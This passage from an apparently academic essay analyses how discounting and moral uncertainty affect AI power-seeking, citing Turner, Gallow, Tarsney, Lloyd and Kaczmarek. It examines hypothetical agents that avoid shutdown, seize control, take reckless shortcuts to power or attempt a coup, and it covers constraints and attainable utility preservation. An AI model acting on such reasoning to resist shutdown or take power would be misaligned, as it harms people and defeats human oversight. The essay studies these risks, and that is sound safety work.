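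Pitis also sees a drawback in full time consistency, because it lets the preferences of the first period decide everything that follows. As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of earlier preferences gradually fades. In one test, the agent slowly comes to value playing every tenth day. With full consistency, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its original standards. If it ignores its earlier preferences, it plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.64. If the influence of its earlier preferences fades slowly, it plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.16.

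### Which theorems apply

The simplest way to restore the conditions of the theorems is for the agent to follow only one theory, as it does under My Favourite Theory. The agent then has one discount factor and one reward function. If it follows the theory with γ = 0.5, only the results that hold at every γ apply to it. If it follows an undiscounted theory, the shutdown results may also apply. However, the agent ignores every other theory, including those on which far more is at stake.

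Adding a record of past discounting to the state restores a single γ and a reward that depends only on the state. But if each theory's discount factor is constant, the record changes at every step. *Off* on day 10 and *off* on day 11 become different states, so the agent can never stay in one state. Corollary 6.14, which supports shutdown avoidance, requires states in which the agent can stay. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, and the record makes the number infinite.

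*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that problems with several discount factors have an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some number of steps, meaning that it no longer depends on the time. By then, the most patient theory has almost all the weight, and the others can do little more than break ties. Results for that theory's γ then apply to the agent's behaviour, but only among the options it still has. In the stop-or-wait example, the agent that gave its two theories equal total weight stopped immediately in about 93% of cases, and in those cases the farsighted theory had no later choice to influence.

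The results that require one action to offer a copy of another action's futures are more robust, because their reasoning does not need a single discount factor. In the eight-state world, if a mixture of theories favours going left, swapping the values of the two rooms in every theory makes it favour going right, whatever weight each theory gives to each step. Going right is therefore better for at least as many arrangements of the values as going left.

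This extension applies to an agent that can bind itself to a plan, and to one that wrongly assumes it will follow its plan. It can fail for an agent that foresees that it will change its mind. For example, Pitis's agent gets 3.00 from a menu with only work but 1.00 from a menu with both work and play, even though the second menu includes every future in the first.

Time inconsistency causes more trouble for the results at γ = 1. Suppose an agent combines a near-term theory with long-run average reward, and is in a comfortable state. It could leave for a much better permanent state, but the first step would be slightly unpleasant. Staying one more day has no effect on the long-run average, so even a tiny near-term benefit is enough reason to stay. The same is true every day, so the agent stays forever, even though it always plans to leave. Corollary 6.14 implies that, for most goals, an average-optimal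 agent would leave.

Shutdown is different because the agent cannot postpone the loss. Entering *off* immediately and permanently removes every other long-run outcome. If an undiscounted theory has unlimited weight, as it does on a common scale, no finite near-term benefit can outweigh that loss. Such an agent therefore still has reason to avoid shutdown, even though it may never reach the better outcomes for which it stayed on.

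### Binding a future self as power-seeking

An agent that removes its own options gives up power by Turner and co-authors' measure. In the first example, removing *hug* would reduce the POWER of *wait* from 2/3 to 1/2. An agent that binds itself makes most possible goals harder to achieve in order to secure the one it has now.

Binding a later self looks more like seeking power if that self is a separate party. Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compares the problem to brothers who take turns controlling an estate. The brother in charge may set up an irrevocable trust because he knows the next brother will have different priorities. The trust gives him control over decisions the next brother would otherwise make.

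How much power is at stake depends on how the agent restricts later choices. An agent that deletes a game from its own computer restricts only itself. An agent that places an endowment under permanent rules also restricts the trustees and anyone else who might later have had a say in its use. In the earlier example, such rules would leave 34% of the endowment after a thousand years instead of 15%, and all of it would still be committed to the original plan.

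But commitment often requires other people to have power over the agent. Strotz's paper begins with Odysseus telling his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The plan works only if the crew can refuse his later orders. An agent powerful enough to overrule everyone else could still destroy an option, but it could not rely on others to hold it to a promise. A time-inconsistent agent that foresees this has a reason to leave some power to others.

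## What do near-term theories change about keeping options open?

Near-term theories change which options an agent keeps and how fast it tries to gain power, but they don't remove the reason to have power. An agent that cares mainly about the next few years still benefits from having choices in those years, and it may prefer a quick, risky route to power over a slow, safe one. A moral constraint on the agent's present conduct blocks power-seeking more directly than a short horizon does. Whether the agent follows this constraint depends on how it combines its theories. If it takes a weighted average, large enough later benefits can outweigh the constraint, while an agent that bargains between its theories may still follow it.

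### Which options count

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking relative to a discount factor, γ. One action seeks more POWER than another at a given γ if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER at that γ. The same action can therefore seek more POWER than an alternative for a farsighted agent and less for a short-sighted one.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes the extremes γ = 0 and γ = 1, assuming that actions have deterministic results and that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. A short-sighted agent can gain POWER by moving closer to its options, and at γ = 0 it gains the most by moving to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is never gains POWER by moving, because it already counts every outcome it could eventually reach.

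For example, a charity might choose between starting relief work and training its staff. Relief work offers three projects at the next step, all of which lead to the same permanent state. Training offers no choice at the next step, but then a choice of three permanent states. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1,

POWER(relief) = 3/4 − γ/4 and POWER(training) = 1/2 + γ/4.

At γ = 0.1, relief has POWER 0.725 and training has 0.525. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, and at γ = 0.9 the figures swap. If starting relief and starting training are equally rewarding in themselves, relief is also optimal for most reward draws when γ is below 0.5, and training is when γ is above 0.5. Agents with low γ and agents with high γ therefore both value options, but they would choose different ones.

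Theories with the same horizon can also disagree about which position gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every plausible spread of goals, which position an agent is more likely to choose. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the others equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four possible outcomes, the values are:

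| What the agent can do | Only one outcome is bad | Only one outcome is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Make one outcome more likely | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if it finds most nearly as bad as possible. A presentist who would accept almost any future without a disaster in the next few decades is easy to please. A totalist who thinks nearly all possible value lies in a few futures where humanity settles the galaxy is hard to please. An agent that averages the values in the table prefers the power to rule out an outcome if its credence in the easy-to-please theory is above 50%, and the other kind of power if it is below 50%.

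Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. Any agent that maximises expected utility finds it at least as good as every other position. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or seeking power has serious drawbacks. For a near-term theory, delay is one of those drawbacks. Absolute power in 100 years is worth nothing to a presentist if everyone now alive will be dead by then.

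### Spending now or gaining power quickly

A near-term theory usually favours meeting present needs over accumulating resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The system has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would only delay the milk.

Gallow also finds an opposite tendency, towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are many prizes and the agent doesn't mind waiting, it will almost certainly wait on the first day, because at least one later prize is probably better. Discounting weakens this tendency. Suppose a new prize comes every day forever, and the agent knows all the prizes' values in advance. If the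 values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent takes the first prize about 12% of the time at γ = 0.99, 36% at γ = 0.9 and 73% at γ = 0.5.

But a near-term theory can favour gaining power quickly if present needs are urgent. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks, the system gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds, since this is the fastest way to find a cure.

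Suppose an agent can take either a quick or a slow route to power. The quick route takes one year and succeeds half the time. The slow route takes 20 years, because it depends on winning people's trust, but it succeeds 90% of the time. Once the agent has power, it can provide a steady benefit to everyone, and a failed attempt achieves nothing. The table gives the value of each route as a fraction of the value of having power now.

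| Theory | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's rate, 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Nordhaus's rate, 1.5% | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Presentism, with everyone living to 80 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Highest rate in the survey of experts, 8% | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Any constant discount rate above about 3.1% favours the quick route. If that route would also do lasting damage to institutions, most of the damage would count for little under a near-term theory. So a near-term theory that makes an agent reluctant to spend decades building power can also make it more willing to take a reckless shortcut.

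An agent that gains power quickly doesn't have to keep it. Turner's thesis describes an agent that seeks as much POWER as it can at one step and as little as it can at the next, and compares it to a consumer who earns money to spend it. Similarly, an agent acting on a near-term theory might raise a large sum and spend it all within a year.

A longer horizon might make the system in Russell's example willing to run slower trials, but it would not rule out using people as test subjects if that still led to the best result. The system needs a moral constraint to rule that out.

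### Constraints on what the agent may do now

Many moral theories forbid an agent to kill, steal or deceive even when doing so would produce more good later. Thorstad's point about the bank robbery relies on scruples of this kind. These constraints apply when the agent acts, so they can rule out a power-seeking act that would otherwise be best at every discount factor.

The power-seeking theorems cannot easily represent such constraints, because rewards in Turner and colleagues' model depend on the agent's current state, not on how it got there. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, whose outcomes leave out relevant information such as what the agent chose, from "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes include it. In a grand-world decision, an agent can prefer a future in which it did not seize power to an otherwise identical one in which it did. To represent this preference in a Markov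 decision process, a modeller would have to add a record of the agent's conduct to each state.

Tarsney considers whether an aversion to seeking power would undermine instrumental convergence. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion seems no more likely than an attraction, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. This symmetry doesn't hold for moral theories. Taking control from people without their consent is objectionable under many serious theories and good in itself under hardly any.

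Whether a constraint prevents an action in a weighted average depends on the size of the wrong. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a theory on which seizing control is a wrong of size K, and credence 0.1 in a farsighted theory with γ = 0.999 on which seizing control improves every later step by y. With both theories on a common scale and weighted as in the earlier two-theory example, the constraint prevents the seizure only if K is more than 111 times y. If γ is 0.999999, K must be more than about 111,000 times y. The wrong counts once, while the benefit recurs at every step, so any fixed K is too small once γ is close enough to 1.

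The corresponding case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) is a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man called George in front of it. The agent has 90% credence in a theory that forbids pushing George and 10% in one that requires it. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the agent should not push him. Averaging gives the same answer if violating George's rights is at least a ninth as bad as one death, because pushing him saves only one life on balance. If pushing him would save a million lives on balance, averaging would give that answer only if the violation were at least as bad as about 111,000 deaths.

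One response is to make K infinite, so that no benefit can outweigh the wrong. But then the slightest credence in the constraint is enough to forbid the act, and even a tiny risk of violating the constraint has infinite disvalue. If the agent also has some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting people die, averaging runs into the earlier problem of conflicting infinite values. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a different treatment of risk, proposed by Sergio Tenenbaum, in which constraints apply mainly to intentional acts and adding risk changes what kind of act the agent performs. Such a theory may not assign acts the kind of values that an expected-value calculation needs.

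Kaczmarek and colleagues also doubt that absolute constraints share a scale with utilitarian values, because an absolutist theory only permits or forbids options, while some forms of utilitarianism only rank outcomes. Normalising the theories would protect the constraint more, since in a choice between two options, it would prevail whenever the agent's credence in it exceeded one half.

### Following one theory

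Under My Favourite Theory, an agent acts only on the theory in which it has the most credence, so that theory sets its horizon. If the agent has credence 0.4 in a near-term theory and 0.3 in each of two farsighted theories, it acts on the near-term theory, even though it thinks a farsighted theory is probably correct. The horizon can also change abruptly. An agent that has saved for decades might spend everything after its credence in a farsighted theory falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

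Lloyd also discusses My Favourite Option, under which the agent chooses the option most likely to be best. Suppose the agent has credence 0.4 in the near-term theory and 0.3 in each of the two farsighted theories. If both farsighted theories recommend waiting, the agent waits, because their combined credence is 0.6.

Either rule can make an agent keep its options open more often than averaging would. In the earlier example, the agent that averaged two theories took *candy*, although both theories favoured waiting at any γ above 0.6. At such a γ, an agent that follows either theory waits, and so does one that follows My Favourite Option. An agent that waits then has to choose *chocolate* or *hug*, each of which is worthless according to one of the theories.

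Lloyd regards a similar result as a reason to doubt both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. In Lloyd's case, option A scores 10 on one theory and −10 on the other, option C scores the reverse, and option B scores 9 on both. If the agent has 51% credence in the theory that favours A, both rules recommend A. Many people think the agent should hedge by choosing B.

### Giving each theory a share

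Bargaining approaches treat an agent's moral theories as parties who have to agree on what the agent should do. In Lloyd's property-rights approach, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other.

Lloyd's main example is a donor with 60% credence in a near-term theory that favours global health charities and 40% credence in a theory that favours charities for future generations. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar to the preferred cause is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. A donor who averages the two theories' values on a common scale, weighted by credence, gives everything to global health. Under the property-rights approach, the donor gives 60% to global health and 40% to future generations.

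Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this approach using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from economics. With two theories, it chooses the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best agreement stays the same. A farsighted theory therefore cannot dominate the agent's decisions just by assigning them enormous stakes.

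In an earlier proposal, the "moral parliament", representatives vote on what to do and don't trade resources. If they decided each issue by simple majority and never traded votes, a theory with 51% of the seats could control every decision, as under My Favourite Theory.

Bargaining can lead to near-term spending even when the parties care mainly about who will exist later. In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor is equally divided between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception charity. If each theory's representative funded its preferred charity, the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on those.

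With equal credences, averaging gives the same answer in this case. If the donor instead has 70% credence in total utilitarianism, then on Kaczmarek and colleagues' numbers, averaging gives everything to the fertility charity, whereas the Nash solution gives it about 34% and the other 66% to nets.

### Trading early resources for later control

Representatives with different horizons can gain by trading across time. In an example from Lloyd, an agent has equal credence in two theories. It receives 100 units of a resource now and 100 later, and must spend each amount when it arrives. The near-term theory mainly values D, which is available only now, and the farsighted theory mainly values F, which is available only later. E is available at both times.

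| Purchase | Value per unit, near-term theory | Value per unit, farsighted theory |
|---|---|---|
| D, now | 10 | 1 |
| E, now or later | 2 | 2 |
| F, later | 1 | 10 |

Without trade, the near-term representative spends 50 units on D now and 50 on E later, while the farsighted one spends 50 on E now and 50 on F later. These purchases are worth 500 + 200 + 50 = 750 on each theory. Both representatives do better if the near-term one controls all the spending now and the farsighted one all the spending later. The agent then buys 100 units of D and 100 of F, which are worth 1,100 on each theory.

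An agent that averaged these values would make the same purchases. But if the farsighted theory's values were more than eight times as large, averaging would make the agent buy E now instead of D. Under the property-rights approach, the near-term theory would still get D, because the size of the other theory's values does not affect what its representative owns.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how to share resources efficiently among people with different discount factors. They find that, under standard assumptions, the group's discount rate falls over time even though each member's rate is constant.

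For example, suppose that a farsighted representative with Stern's discount rate and a near-term one with Nordhaus's each receive half of the earlier endowment. Every year, each spends a fraction of its remaining share equal to its discount rate. In the first year, the near-term representative spends 0.75% of the original endowment and the farsighted one spends 0.05%. The near-term representative remains the larger spender for about 193 years, but after a century the farsighted one controls 80% of what is left. Total spending falls by about 1.4% a year at first and eventually by close to 0.1% a year.

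| Years from now | Left if the agent divides the endowment once | Left if it keeps redividing equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 45% |
| 500 | 30% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.03% |

If the agent kept redividing the endowment according to its credences, the near-term representative would receive half of the farsighted one's savings each time. The last column assumes that both keep spending at the same rates, but a farsighted representative that expected to lose its savings would save less. If the agent divides the endowment only once, it has to keep track of which theories have already had their share. This record shows that the agent has spent the near-term theory's money, but unlike the changing weights in the twins example, it doesn't imply that the theory has become less likely to be true.

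The economist Robert Becker proved a related result in 1980. If households differ in patience and can't borrow against future wages, the most patient household owns all the capital in the long-run steady state, and the others live on their wages. The return on capital then equals the most patient household's discount rate, which is too low for the others to want to save. Similarly, an agent with a regular income could keep giving near-term theories their share of that income each year while farsighted theories came to control everything the agent had accumulated. If near-term representatives could also sell their claims to later income, they might end up with almost no influence.

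In Lloyd's view, these contracts should not bind an agent whose credences change. At each decision, the agent should instead work out what its representatives would have agreed to if it had always had its current credences and evidence. A farsighted theory therefore keeps control of the savings only as long as the agent still finds the theory plausible.

### Bargaining over a constraint

An agent unsure which of two moral theories is right can compromise by keeping one theory's constraint and spending money as the other recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in totalism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which not killing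 matters far more. If she decides both questions together, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice that matters more to it. An agent deciding whether to seize power could reach a similar compromise by ruling out coercion and saving what it can obtain honestly.

The result depends on how the agent groups its decisions. If Jenny considers each decision separately, no trade between the theories is possible, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent should consider together all the decisions it can make together, which would include Jenny's two.

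When the representatives have nothing to trade, one version of the approach holds a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it. The agent would then have a 10% chance of pushing George. This is especially worrying for irreversible acts. If an agent had 10% credence in theories that favoured a coup and held a separate lottery at each opportunity, it would be more likely than not to have attempted one by the seventh opportunity. In another version, the agent takes whichever action is most likely to win the lottery, so it never attempts the coup. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether randomising is acceptable in the trolley case.

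### Options for the agent and options for other people

The discussion so far has been about an agent keeping its own options open, but Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have argued for keeping humanity's options open. Bostrom says we may be deeply mistaken about what is ultimately valuable, so we should preserve our ability to learn more and change course. Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take time to reflect on what kind of future to aim for. These arguments favour leaving important choices to people, which may require a powerful agent to hold less power than it could.

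In the case of *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug*, suppose the agent doesn't expect to learn which theory is correct, but people will learn it with probability q. If they do, they act on it, and otherwise they choose at random. Leaving the choice to them is worth 0.5 + 0.5q per step once they have chosen. Without discounting, this is better than taking *candy* if q is more than 20%. So an agent that would give up options if it had to choose among them itself can have a good reason to preserve them for people.

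Near-term theories limit how long the agent should wait to learn which moral theory is correct. Even if people are certain to find the correct theory, the longest worthwhile delay is about 511 years at Stern's discount rate, 34 years at Nordhaus's and six years at a rate of 8%. In the survivor example, a presentist would wait up to about 18 years. Long periods of reflection are therefore much easier to justify on farsighted theories.

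An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. In an example from Tarsney, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other, which is likely when the issue is how to shape humanity's future.

Turner's thesis proposes attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages an agent from both gaining and losing power. At each step, the method measures how much an action would change the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. It then penalizes the action in proportion to the average size of these changes, whether they are increases or decreases. The hope is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will still be able to pursue the right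 one when people correct its instructions.

The discount factor, γ, affects how well this works. If rewards are between 0 and 1, moving between two states that the agent can reach from each other in one step changes its ability to achieve a goal by at most 1. The limit for any change is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 but only 2 at γ = 0.5. At a low γ, the penalty for an irreversible change therefore can't be much larger than the penalty for a harmless, reversible one. The method also measures only the agent's own abilities, so it protects other people's options only when changes to those options also change the agent's abilities.

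Gallow doubts that disempowering people would preserve an agent's own options. Gallow finds that agents with random desires are more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. Such an agent may not favor removing people who could threaten its survival, because other decision-makers tend to force an agent to make decisions, so a future without them may contain fewer choices. A tendency towards having more choices is also different from a tendency towards safety. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option.

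Thorstad uses Gallow's argument against the view that agents would take everyone's resources to keep their options open, and adds that an agent could value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. A defender of that view could reply that the number of choices an agent faces is a poor measure of its power. A ruler with no rivals might face fewer decisions than a politician but have far more control over each result.

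This reply is weaker for a morally uncertain agent. Control over the result helps only if the agent can work out which result to choose, and other people may have arguments and experiences that would help it decide. If the agent removes or silences them, it can still act on any moral theory, but it loses one of its best chances of finding out which is correct.
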